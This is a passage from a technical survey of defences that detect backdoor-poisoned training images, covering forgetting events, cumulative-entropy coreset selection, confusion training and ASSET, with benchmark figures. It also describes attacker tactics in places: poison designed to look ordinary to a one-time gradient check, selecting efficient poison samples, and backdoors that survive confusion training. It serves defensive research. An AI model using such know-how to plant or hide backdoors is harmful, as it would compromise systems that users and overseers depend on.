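Using activation gradients avoids computing a separate weight gradient for each image. Each image has its own activations, so one backward pass gives a separate activation gradient for each image. The table gives storage needs for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, whose last layers have 512 channels.

| What the defender stores | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Full weight gradient of every image, once | 560 billion |
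| Activation gradient of every image, one 512-channel layer | 26 million |
| One checkpoint of the model | 11 million |
| Output gradient of every image, once | 0.5 million |

GAS stores checkpoints and recalculates gradients from them, which saves space but repeats the work for each checkpoint. EPIC needs little more than the output gradients, and it lengthened a 200-epoch run from 78 minutes to between 88 and 110 minutes. AGPD took about 5 minutes after the model was trained. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AGPD paper, warns that searching every layer could take a lot of computation for large models and datasets.

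Using only the last layer's gradient can miss the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the gradients of triggered test images and found that the first and last layers together held 0.04% of the weights but contributed more than half of the gradient's length. Which of the two contributed more depended on the trigger. They therefore also tested a version of GAS that rescales each layer's gradient separately, so that no layer dominates.

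### What one reading leaves out

A measurement taken from a trained model can show that the model arrives at an image's label in an unusual way, but not why. When Yuan and colleagues added 1,000 clean images from other classes to the target class with the wrong label, AGPD still detected every poisoned image but also removed many of the mislabeled ones. A rare natural subgroup, such as seaplanes among ordinary airplanes, might stand out in the same way.

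An attacker may also be able to evade a check that measures gradients only once. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that someone who simulates training can design poison whose gradients look ordinary at the end of it. Keeping them ordinary throughout training is harder, because the poison has to push the model towards the attacker's goal at some point.

Even without such an attacker, a single reading cannot show how often the model lost and relearned an image before finally fitting it.

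## Forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies a training example that it had previously classified correctly. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues introduced the measure in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) to find out which examples in unpoisoned data a network repeatedly forgets and relearns.

To count these events, the defender stores each image's last mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and a running count, both starting at zero. When the image comes up in a training batch, the defender compares the model's prediction with the label to get a new mark. If the last mark was 1 and the new one is 0, the count goes up by one. The defender saves the new mark before the training step changes the weights. The table applies this to four invented images over ten epochs, with R for right and W for wrong.

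| Image | Marks, epochs 1 to 10 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | W W R W R R R R R R | 1 |
| Frog with white square, labeled "airplane" | R R R R R R R R R R | 0 |
| Frog without a trigger, labeled "airplane" by mistake | W W R W W R W R R W | 3 |
| Blurred cat that the model never learns | W W W W W W W W W W | 0 |

The cat and the frog with the white square both have a count of zero, even though the cat is very hard for the model to learn and the frog is very easy. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank images the model never learns as if their count were infinite.

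The count of forgetting events is a lower bound, because the model can misclassify an image and then classify it correctly again between two checks. With batches of 100 images, the weights change 500 times before the same CIFAR-10 image comes up again.

### What networks forget in ordinary data

In five training runs on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, Toneva and colleagues found 15,628 images, 31.3% of the training set, that the network learned and never forgot in any run. For handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%. The never-forgotten CIFAR-10 images mostly showed obvious objects, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most-forgotten ones looked unusual for their class. Removing the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events barely affected test accuracy.

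They also gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The images forgotten most often were mislabeled, and every mislabeled image the network learned was later forgotten at least once. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. Heavy pixel noise raised the counts similarly.

Forgetting counts are fairly reproducible, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. Toneva and colleagues also shuffled the gradients to see how much forgetting random weight changes would cause, and no image was forgotten more than twice. A count of one or two is therefore weak evidence about an image.

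Images that the network learned later tended to have more forgetting events, but the rank correlation was only 0.56, so forgetting counts could in principle provide information that early loss doesn't.

### Two opposite predictions for poison

If a trigger is easy to learn, the model should fit the poisoned images early and rarely forget them. But a frog with a white square and the label "airplane" is also a mislabeled frog, and models often forget mislabeled images. Each time training improves the model's recognition of frogs, it pushes the prediction for this image back towards "frog".

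Which effect is larger should depend on the strength of the trigger. With an extremely faint trigger, the poisoned frog is just a mislabeled image and should have a high forgetting count. As the trigger gets stronger, the count should fall until it is below that of ordinary clean images. At some strength in between, poisoned and clean images should have similar counts, so the count can't distinguish them.

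*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports this pattern for the Blend attack on CIFAR-10. The forgetting ratio of the poisoned images fell as the overlay became stronger and as the poisoning rate rose, but it dropped below that of the clean images only when both were large enough. The paper's explanation is that all poisoned images push the model towards one class, so their weight updates are more concentrated. The logistic regression example also depends on trigger strength and poisoning rate.

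A defender who knows neither quantity can't tell which end of the ranking to inspect. The examples forgotten most often also include labeling errors and unusual photographs, and almost a third of CIFAR-10 is never forgotten. Clean-label poison should rarely be forgotten because its labels are correct, though added noise like that in Narcissus could make the model forget it more often.

### Which poisoned images matter most

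Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted forgetting events among poisoned images in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*. They added 2,500 Blend images labeled "airplane" to the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and trained a VGG-16 network for 60 epochs. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a smaller network, VGG-13, in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*. That network forgot about 38% of the poisoned images at least once, averaged over five runs.

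Xia and colleagues then removed more and more of the poisoned images and measured the attack success rate. When they removed images at random, the rate fell from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten images first, it barely fell until 40% of the poison was gone. It declined somewhat between 40% and 60%, then dropped rapidly as the removals reached images the network had forgotten at least once.

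Poisoned images that the network never forgets are largely redundant, like the easy clean images that Toneva and colleagues could leave out of training. The vanishing gradients that Flynn and colleagues described may explain this, since an image that the network keeps forgetting also keeps producing large gradients, so the network keeps learning the trigger from it.

This is a problem for a detector that flags every image the model never forgets. If the 31.3% rate that Toneva and colleagues found applies to the clean images here, the detector would flag about 1,650 poisoned images and 15,650 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged images would be poisoned. The true proportion could well be lower, because the 31.3% counts only images that were stable in five runs, and a defender with a single run would probably see more stable clean images. The roughly 850 poisoned images left in the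 data would be the ones that contribute most to the backdoor, so a true positive rate of 66% would greatly overstate the protection.

In Xia and colleagues' tests, the number of poisoned images with more than one forgetting event stayed about the same as more poisoned images were added. They suggest that with more examples the network learns the trigger so easily that differences between the images no longer show. An attacker can also use forgetting-event counts to choose which images to poison, and doing so gave the same attack success with 47% to 75% of the usual number of poisoned images.

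Few studies have directly tested how well forgetting counts detect poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* compares whole groups of images, and Xia and colleagues counted forgetting events only among poisoned images, so neither gives a false positive rate. The closest test comes from a study that used the counts to decide which images to keep.

### Keeping the images that stay uncertain

Coreset selection means choosing a subset of the training data that trains a model nearly as well as the full set. Many selection methods favour examples that the model finds hard. If the poisoned examples are easy, such a method should leave out many of them without searching for them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) built a defence called ABCS on this idea in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*.

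They first tried three existing scores on CIFAR-10 with 5% Blend poison, keeping the images that scored highest:

- the number of forgetting events
- GraNd, the length of an image's gradient, measured in randomly initialised networks
- EL2N, the length of the output gradient (a close proxy for the loss), accumulated over epochs

All three scores selected subsets that gave good accuracy on clean images, but only EL2N kept the attack success rate low, at 2% to 6%. Its subset still contained a noticeable amount of poison, and EL2N failed against WaNet.

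Selecting images by forgetting counts therefore did not stop a fairly simple attack. The results of Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because a method that keeps often-forgotten images also keeps the most effective poisoned ones.

#### Why sums are steadier than snapshots

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested three measures of the model's uncertainty, which ignore the label. When they selected 40% of the images using the uncertainty at a single epoch, the subset occasionally contained little poison but more often a lot. The problem got worse late in training, when the model was confident about nearly everything. Accumulating the scores over epochs left almost no poison in the subset for entropy and margin, but it didn't work for the third measure, least confidence.

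Chance explains part of the difference. Whether a model gets a borderline image right at a given epoch depends partly on the batches it has just trained on. Suppose one image has a 10% chance of a forgetting event at each epoch and another has a 2% chance. At any one epoch, most likely neither has an event, but after 60 epochs the first will have had about six on average and the second about one. A sum also retains differences from early epochs that have disappeared by the end of training.

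#### Cumulative entropy

The score that worked best, cumulative entropy or CENT, starts from the Shannon entropy of the model's prediction for image x at epoch t,

H_t(x) = −Σ_c p_t(c|x) · ln p_t(c|x)

where c runs over the classes. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. CENT rescales the entropies at each epoch and averages them over T epochs:

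CENT(x) = (1/T) · Σ_t (H_t(x) − min_t) / (max_t − min_t)

Here min_t and max_t are the lowest and highest entropies of any training image at epoch t. The formula rescales each epoch's entropies to between 0 and 1, so large early values cannot dominate the sum, as they may have done when Telltale used full loss trajectories.

Ignoring the label may help with poison that the model keeps forgetting. Suppose the model gives the frog with the white square a probability of 93% for "frog", 5% for "airplane" and 2% for "truck", and an update then swaps the probabilities for "frog" and "airplane". The entropy is 0.30 both times, well below the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. EL2N falls from 1.33 to 0.09, and a swap back would count as a forgetting event. An image that flips between two confident answers would therefore look hard by EL2N and forgetting events but easy by CENT. This can't be the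 whole explanation, because least confidence also ignores the label and still let in a lot of poison.

ABCS trains for 10 warm-up epochs, which it uses to set the size of the subset, and then accumulates entropy over 40 more. During those 40, it also makes the model less certain about images that already have high entropy, to widen the gap between them and the rest. Finally, it trains a new model on the selected images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, where every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence. Low Frequency uses a smooth pattern as its trigger, and Adaptive Blend puts only random pieces of a faint overlay on the training images.

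| Attack | Poison left in the subset | Attack success: ABCS | Attack success: Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Blend | 0.00% | 0.8% | 35.0% |
| CL | 0.00% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Dynamic | 0.01% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| ISSBA | 0.00% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | 0.20% | 0.9% | 60.0% |
| Low Frequency | 0.19% | 3.0% | 41.4% |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.54% | 5.7% | 62.4% |

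Average accuracy on clean images was 94.4%, the same as without a defence, and the whole procedure took about as long as an ordinary training run. With 1% poison, a few more poisoned images entered the subset, but the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

In the WaNet tests, cumulative entropy alone left some poison in the subset, and both the warm-up and the deliberate disruption reduced it further, so these results don't show that entropy in undisturbed training is enough.

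ABCS is also more a robust-training method than a detector. It keeps only about 55% of the dataset, so it rejects more than 40% of the clean images along with the poison. This reduces accuracy almost not at all, because the rejected images are mostly easy ones.

### Short training leaves little to count

A forgetting event occurs when an image is classified correctly at one epoch and incorrectly at the next, so an image can have at most one event for every two epochs. The limit is 30 over 60 epochs, one over three epochs, and zero in a single epoch. In the earlier illustration, the images had a 10% or 2% chance of a forgetting event at each epoch. After three epochs, the probability of having no events would be 81% and 96% respectively, so the counts would hardly distinguish them. On CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues needed about 25 epochs for a reasonable ranking and 75 for a very stable one.

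People who adapt a pre-trained model often train for only a few epochs. Over five epochs, an image can have at most two forgetting events, no more than random weight changes alone produced in Toneva and colleagues' test. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which examples to poison in attacks on pre-trained models of program code. On the task of recognising equivalent pieces of code, choosing by forgetting events worked poorly for at least one of five kinds of trigger. The other published scores in the comparison had the same weakness, so the small number of forgetting events may not be the reason.

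Short training affects entropy less because each epoch gives a graded value rather than a binary mark. When Zhao and Wressnegger applied ABCS to pre-trained text classifiers, they used 5 warm-up epochs and 10 selection epochs, at a tenth of the final training's learning rate. The attack success rate on film-review sentences was 4.9% for a rare-word trigger and 12.7% for a trigger based on sentence structure.

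## Confusion training

ABCS disrupts training slightly to widen an existing difference between clean and poisoned images. Confusion training, a detection method from Qi and colleagues, is much more disruptive. It ruins a model's ability to recognise ordinary images and then flags the training examples whose labels the model still predicts.

### Why the defender should interfere

An attacker can design the poison to weaken the signal that a detector gets from ordinary training, for instance by adding cover examples. But the defender controls the training. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's "home field" advantage and argue that most detectors don't use it. A model trained only for detection doesn't have to be accurate. If it misclassified every clean image and gave every poisoned image its planted label, it would be a perfect detector. The defender could then discard it and train a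 proper model on the cleaned data.

They also argue formally that, for any false positive rate the defender will accept, the best training procedure allows a maximum true positive rate at least as high as ordinary training does, because ordinary training is one of the options. This is true but weak, since nobody can calculate those rates without knowing which examples are poisoned, and a badly chosen procedure can do worse than ordinary training. The case for interfering with training therefore depends on finding a procedure that works.

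The choice of network also matters. With 0.3% Adaptive Blend poison on CIFAR-10, the latent representations of poisoned and clean images separated much more clearly in a ResNet-18 than in a ResNet-20, which has about a fortieth as many weights.

### The training step

The defender needs a reserved clean set, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and starts from a model trained normally on the suspect data, backdoor included. Qi and colleagues found that this starting point makes the procedure more stable. Training then continues for 6,000 steps. Each step combines a batch of suspect images, with the labels they came with, and a batch of reserved images with random wrong labels, and minimises

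[ℓ(suspect) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled)] / λ

where ℓ is the average cross-entropy loss on a batch. Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the mislabelled images account for 95% of the weight. At the end, the defender runs the model on every training image and flags those whose label it still predicts.

By training on mislabelled batches, the defender carries out a second poisoning attack. A reserved photograph of a truck might be labelled "frog" at one step and "ship" the next time it is used, which breaks the link between trucks and the label "truck". No reserved image has a white square, so these batches don't contradict the rule that a white square means airplane, and the suspect batches keep reinforcing it. *ASSET* (2023) also uses a trusted set to make a model treat clean and poisoned data differently, but it trains in opposite directions on the trusted and suspect sets instead of using random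 labels.

The random labels must change at every step. If batches hold 128 images, as in the ordinary training runs, each of the 2,000 reserved images comes up about 384 times. With a fixed wrong label, the network could memorise that one particular truck is a "ship" and still classify all other trucks correctly. It would then predict the label of nearly every suspect image, and the defender would flag the entire dataset.

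The draw also has to exclude the true label. Suppose the network can't distinguish reserved trucks from suspect ones and fits the mixture of labels for trucks as closely as possible. The suspect batches put 5% of the weight on "truck", and the reserved batches spread the other 95% evenly over the other nine labels. The network then gives "truck" a probability of 5% and each other label 10.6%, so "truck" comes last. If the draw included all ten labels, "truck" would get 14.5% and each other label 9.5%, and the network would still classify trucks correctly.

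This calculation is incomplete. For GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs, it would give the correct label 5% and each wrong label only 2.3%, even with the true label excluded. Yet confusion training worked on that dataset. The network probably never settles into the calculated balance, because each new batch of random labels pushes it somewhere else.

The reserved images don't need to be labelled by hand. The method uses the true label only to avoid assigning it, and the first model's predictions are accurate enough for that. At 94% accuracy, the first model misclassifies about 6% of the reserved images, and the random draw gives one in nine of those its true label, so fewer than 1% of the random labels are correct by accident. The reserved images must still be free of the trigger, because mislabelled images with white squares would also damage the backdoor.

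### Two images in one round

The table follows a clean truck and a frog with a white square and the label "airplane". The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Truck: probability of "truck" | Loss | Prediction | Frog: probability of "airplane" | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | truck | 0.99 | 0.01 | airplane |
| After 500 confusion steps | 0.30 | 1.20 | truck | 0.93 | 0.07 | airplane |
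| After 6,000 confusion steps | 0.05 | 3.00 | ship | 0.85 | 0.16 | airplane |

After ordinary training, the model fits both images, and their losses are too close to tell them apart. Training on the mislabelled batches then raises the truck's loss because it resembles the reserved trucks. The frog also resembles the reserved frogs, but that helps it keep its planted label, "airplane". The mislabelled batches train the model to predict any class except "frog" for a frog, which removes the strongest evidence against "airplane", so the prediction depends on the white square.

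Clean-label poison doesn't get this help. An airplane picture with faint SIG stripes still shows an airplane, and the mislabelled batches train the model away from the label "airplane" for such pictures, so the model will predict that label only if the stripes outweigh the rest of the picture. They did in Qi and colleagues' tests, but Gao and colleagues report that confusion training fails on Narcissus, and *RPP* (2026) gives a true positive rate of only 22.1% for that attack.

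### Concentrating the poison

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a suspect batch of 128 images contains a poisoned one less than half the time, so a single round may reinforce the backdoor too weakly. Qi and colleagues therefore run six rounds. After each of the first five, the defender ranks all the images by loss and keeps only those with the lowest loss as suspect data. The next round starts with ordinary training on this smaller set. The table shows how the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 would grow if every poisoned image survived each cut.

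| Round | Images in the suspect set | Share if 500 are poisoned | Share if 150 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50% | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 100% | 30% |

In the logistic regression example, the trigger's contribution grows in proportion to the poisoned share of the data, so raising that share from 1% to 50% would make the contribution 50 times larger. At the same time, the clean examples that could restore normal recognition disappear.

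A poisoned image only has to rank in the lower half to pass the first cut. Each round ranks the whole original dataset, so an image dropped by mistake in one round can return in a later one. The model from the sixth round is then used to check all 50,000 images.

The ordinary training in all six rounds adds up to about 1.8 times a normal run because later rounds use less data. On one graphics card, the whole procedure took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 minutes for Spectral Signatures, which trains a model once.

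### Finding the target classes

Even a badly confused model will predict some clean labels correctly by chance, so the method can mistake clean images for poisoned ones. To limit these false positives, it flags images only in classes that look like the attack's targets.

For each class, the method reduces the latent representation of every image with that label to two numbers. It then splits the images by whether the confused model predicts their label. If the images whose label it predicts are mostly poison, the two groups should lie far apart. The method fits one Gaussian to the whole class and one to each group, then calculates how many times more likely the data are under the separate Gaussians than under the single one, as a geometric mean per image. It counts the class as a target if this ratio is above 2.

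The smaller the poisoned group, the farther apart the two groups must be. If the groups have equal spread and the method has split the class perfectly, then with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 real airplanes, the ratio reaches 2 when the groups are about 6 standard deviations apart. With 150 poisoned images, under the same assumptions, they must be about 10 standard deviations apart. At low poisoning rates, the last rounds must therefore separate the two groups very widely. If the test misses the true target class, the method flags none of the poisoned images in that class, however well the model separates individual images.

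### The theoretical analysis

Qi and colleagues also analyse a simple case mathematically. It has two classes, −1 and +1, and each example is a vector of d numbers with random noise in every position. Examples of class −1 have a constant μ added in k positions, and examples of class +1 have it added in k other positions. The attacker applies a trigger, which adds μ in a third set of k positions, to examples of class −1 and relabels them +1. The classifier is linear, as in the earlier worked example. With only two classes, a wrong label is always the opposite one.

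Gradient descent then produces weights of the form

w = w₀ + Σ β_i · y_i · x_i

where w₀ is the starting point, the sum runs over the suspect and reserved examples, and each β_i is at least zero and measures how much training has used example i. The classifier's margin on any example therefore depends on what that example has in common with each of the others.

For a clean example of class −1, suspect examples of the same class raise the margin, and reserved ones, whose labels are flipped, lower it. Both groups come from the same distribution, so Qi and colleagues expect the effects to roughly cancel. The poisoned examples also have the features of class −1 but are labelled +1, so they push the clean example towards the wrong class. For a poisoned example, other poisoned examples raise the margin through both the shared class features and the trigger. Qi and colleagues conclude that there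 is some number of training steps at which, with high probability, the true positive rate is at least 1 − ε and the false positive rate is at most ε, where ε is exponentially small.

The result holds only under narrow conditions, including that the dimension d be larger than a constant times the square of the number of clean examples. For CIFAR-10 that would mean billions of dimensions, but an image has only 3,072 pixel values. The theorem also shows that a good stopping point exists, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no way to find it.

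A more serious gap is that the calculation by Qi and colleagues covers only clean examples of class −1, not those of the target class, +1. Clean examples of class +1 share no features with the poison apart from noise, so the push that drives class −1 to the wrong side doesn't act on them. A defender is most likely to delete these examples by mistake. In the real algorithm, the 19-to-1 weight on mislabelled images probably pushes them to the wrong side, but the analysis omits this weight. Qi and colleagues offer the analysis as an aid to understanding and say that it provides no guarantees about deep networks.

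### Results on images and malware

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 and with 250 reserved images, averaged over three runs. Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend use cover examples to keep the poisoned images from forming a separate group inside the network.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Caught, 2,000 reserved | False positive rate | Caught, 250 reserved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
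| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Trojan | 0.3% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 11.0% |
| CL | 0.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 13.7% |
| SIG | 2% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 96.2% | 15.8% |
| ISSBA | 2% | 100% | 0.7% | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| WaNet | 5% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| TaCT (source-specific) | 0.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 16.8% |
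| Adaptive Patch | 0.3% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 84.3% | 17.2% |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.3% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 92.7% | 21.4% |

With 2,000 reserved images, the method caught at least 96% of the poisoned images in every attack. When Qi and colleagues trained new models on what remained, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 92.4% or higher. On the same poisoned datasets, Anti-Backdoor Learning worked well against BadNets and Blend but left Dynamic, ISSBA, TaCT and both adaptive attacks with success rates above 95%. Most of these five attacks use triggers that vary or don't always lead to the target class, which should make the poison slower to learn.

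The traffic-sign results support the argument about waiting for a signal better than the CIFAR-10 results do. SPECTRE, a detector that inspects the latent representations of a trained model, caught at least 77.8% of the poisoned examples in each of the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks, but none in four of the nine traffic-sign attacks. Confusion training caught at least 94.2% in each of those nine.

Even the good results include a large number of false positives. In the BadNets test, the method flagged all 150 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, so roughly three quarters of the flagged images were clean.

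On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and 1% poison, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of BadNets, Trojan and Blend images. The false positive rate was 0.1%, and models trained on the cleaned data were as accurate as before. Qi and colleagues suggest that the method works better on a larger and more difficult dataset because the model finds it harder to memorise during the disruption. The class filter could also explain the results. A single ImageNet class holds about 0.1% of the photographs, so a method that found the target class and deleted every clean image in it would also have a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and the loss would barely change average accuracy over 1,000 classes.

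The ImageNet tests also showed that a smaller network can clean the data for a larger one. After a ResNet-18 had removed the poison, Qi and colleagues used the remaining photographs to train a vision transformer with about 13 times as many weights. It reached about 80.7% accuracy, and none of the three triggers worked on it, though the result for each attack comes from a single training run.

Ember is a malware detection dataset that describes 600,000 Windows program files, half of them malicious, by 2,351 numerical features each. The backdoor triggers are combinations of feature values. One attack could change any feature, and the other only features that someone can edit in a working program. Before the defence, the first attack succeeded 84.0% of the time and the second 62.1%. Confusion training caught at least 99.8% of the poison in both cases, and neither backdoor worked after retraining.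 It also wrongly flagged 3% of the clean files, nearly 18,000, which is about three times the number of poisoned files.

### What makes the method fail

The most visible weakness of confusion training is its sensitivity to the size of the reserved set. With 250 images instead of 2,000, the false positive rate reached 21.4%. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up about a tenth of the clean data, so the class filter must have wrongly flagged at least two classes. The smaller set has only about 25 airplanes, which may include no seaplanes. The mislabelled batches would then do little to weaken the link between seaplanes and the label "airplane", so the confused model might still recognise seaplanes, and the defender would flag them. Retrained models still reached at least 91.7% accuracy, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time. CIFAR-10 therefore tolerates the loss of a fifth of its images,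 though a small medical dataset might not.

The tests probably overstate how well the method works, because Qi and colleagues took the reserved images from CIFAR-10's own test set, which closely matches the training data. A defender's photographs from a different camera would match it less well, and the method could then disrupt fewer of the clean training images.

The method's reliability also depends on the network architecture. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, even though Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of training those two networks, since VGG16 lacks the shortcut connections that ease training and DenseNet121 is very deep. A defender can choose a ResNet, but cannot directly tell when a run on real data has failed, because the only sign of failure is the poison it missed.

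Changing the poisoning rate hurt detection less. At rates between 0.1% and 10%, the method caught nearly all the poisoned images in most attacks. It caught somewhat fewer at 0.1% against SIG, Dynamic and the two adaptive attacks, and also missed some Adaptive Patch images at high rates.

Another group got less consistent results. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared confusion training, using 30 reserved images per class, with their own detector on 30 combinations of attack and dataset. Confusion training caught more than 77% of the poison in 24 combinations and 0% in the other six. It failed on Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10, where Qi and colleagues had caught 92.7% with slightly fewer reserved images, so the size of the reserved set can't explain the difference. Each figure is an average over ten runs, so an average of exactly zero means that every run missed every poisoned image.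 A model that separated the images poorly would probably still catch a few. The class filter is a more likely cause, because if it fails to flag the target class, all the poison is missed.

### The premise and the evidence for it

Confusion training makes no assumption about how fast a model learns the poison or what the trigger looks like, but it does assume that the model can still fit the backdoor after the defender has disrupted the normal patterns. In the linear analysis, this assumption holds almost automatically because the trigger occupies its own positions. In a deep network, the trigger and the ordinary features pass through the same layers, so training that disrupts one could also disrupt the other.

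Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested the premise more directly in *BaDExpert*. They took finished models with backdoors and trained them briefly, at a low learning rate, on a small set of clean images with wrong labels. In their BadNets example on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images collapsed while the attack success rate stayed high, and they found similar behaviour across other attacks, datasets and networks. Unlike confusion training, this test used no poisoned images that could have reinforced the backdoor. The separation between clean accuracy and attack success was not always complete, and the low learning rate is part of the method. The work also comes from the same group as confusion training.

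The premise fails for at least one attack, Grond, introduced in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025). Confusion training corrupts Grond's backdoor features along with the normal ones, so detection fails at poisoning rates below 5%. Qi and colleagues say the natural way to attack their method is to use a backdoor that depends on normal recognition, though the method still caught most of the poison when they tested such attacks. They call it an empirical defence without a certified guarantee.

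The method also requires control over the whole network. People who adapt a pre-trained model often freeze most of it and train only a few new layers at the end. *Secure Transfer Learning* studies this case, using a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen network.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested confusion training with 1,000 clean examples, and the method still detected too few of the BadNets and Blend images to produce a clean classifier. The paper argues that this happens because poisoned and clean examples become hard to tell apart when the defender can't retrain the layers beneath the classifier.

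## Other ways of forcing poisoned and clean examples apart

Confusion training flags the examples that a disrupted model still fits. The method in *ASSET* does the opposite by training a separate detector network until poisoned examples have a high loss and clean ones a low loss. Other methods repeatedly split the dataset by loss, or make a backdoored model forget ordinary images. Each of these methods starts from a small trusted set or a rough first split, so an error at the start can undermine every later step.

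### Lowering and raising the same loss

ASSET alternates between lowering a loss on a batch of trusted images and raising the same loss on a batch of suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. A poisoned frog image with a white square shares its frog features with the trusted frogs, but no trusted image has the square. Only the raising step acts on the square, so the loss on the poisoned image ends up high.

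The loss is the variance of the detector's scores for the different classes. With three classes, scores of 4, 1 and 1 have a variance of 2, and scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0. Lowering the variance makes the detector undecided about an image and requires no label. If the suspect images have labels, the step that raises the loss uses ordinary cross-entropy instead, because it separates clean and poisoned images sooner. A detector that is completely undecided between ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.30, so clean images have values near 2.30 and poisoned images have higher ones.

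Confusion training misses the poison if it destroys the backdoor along with normal recognition. ASSET doesn't depend on the backdoor surviving, but its trusted images must represent the clean data well. If they included only ordinary airplanes, for example, nothing would lower the loss on a clean image of a seaplane.

*ASSET* cites Le Cam's bound, a result in statistics, to argue that a good detector must exist. The bound implies that if poisoned and clean images never coincide, some rule separates them without error. It doesn't show that the two training steps will find that rule, and the paper leaves the analysis of the procedure to future work.

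### Concentrating the poison in each batch

The two steps alone often fail when there is little poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a batch of 128 suspect images contains a poisoned one only about 6% of the time, so the raising step acts almost entirely on clean images. Attacks that take many epochs to work are also a problem, because the detector has to train for so long that it memorises which images are trusted and which are suspect, and every suspect image ends up with a high loss.

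ASSET therefore adds an inner step that picks the most suspicious images in each batch, and only those go into the raising step. The defender first trains an ordinary model on the suspect data, then feeds its outputs to a small network with 128 hidden units. This network is trained to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean images appear in both groups, so their labels conflict and the network's output for them stays between 0 and 1. Its output for poisoned images can get close to 1 because they appear only among the suspects. The network is too small to memorise many individual images. The inner step can miss some poisoned images, as long as most of the ones it picks are poisoned.

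With 5% BadNets poison on CIFAR-10, the detector without the inner step caught 39.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than chance. With the inner step, it caught 99.5% of the poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it caught 96.6% even without the inner step.

To set the final threshold, the defender puts aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the other half, and flags every image whose loss is far too high to fit that curve. This step assumes that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the data.

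### Results with labels

The table compares ASSET with confusion training on CIFAR-10. Both used 1,000 trusted images, half of what Qi and colleagues normally gave confusion training.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASSET: caught | False positive rate | Confusion training: caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| Blend | 5% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 4.5% |
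| WaNet | 10% | 90.7% | 8.1% | 95.8% | 2.6% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| CL | 1% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 95.2% | 5.4% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 92.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 5.5% |

Confusion training matched or beat ASSET on several attacks, so most of ASSET's lead in average detection comes from Narcissus. ASSET flagged 23 of the 25 Narcissus images and about 170 clean ones, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7% after retraining. Of the six other detectors in the comparison, one caught three of the Narcissus images and the rest caught none. ASSET did worst on WaNet, where it flagged about 3,600 clean images.

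ASSET also worked over a wide range of poisoning rates. In *ASSET*'s tests with 25 to 25,000 BadNets or Blend images, the method never missed more than 17 poisoned images. Confusion training missed all 25,000 when half the dataset was poisoned, possibly because its settings suit low poisoning rates.

### Data without labels and models trained elsewhere

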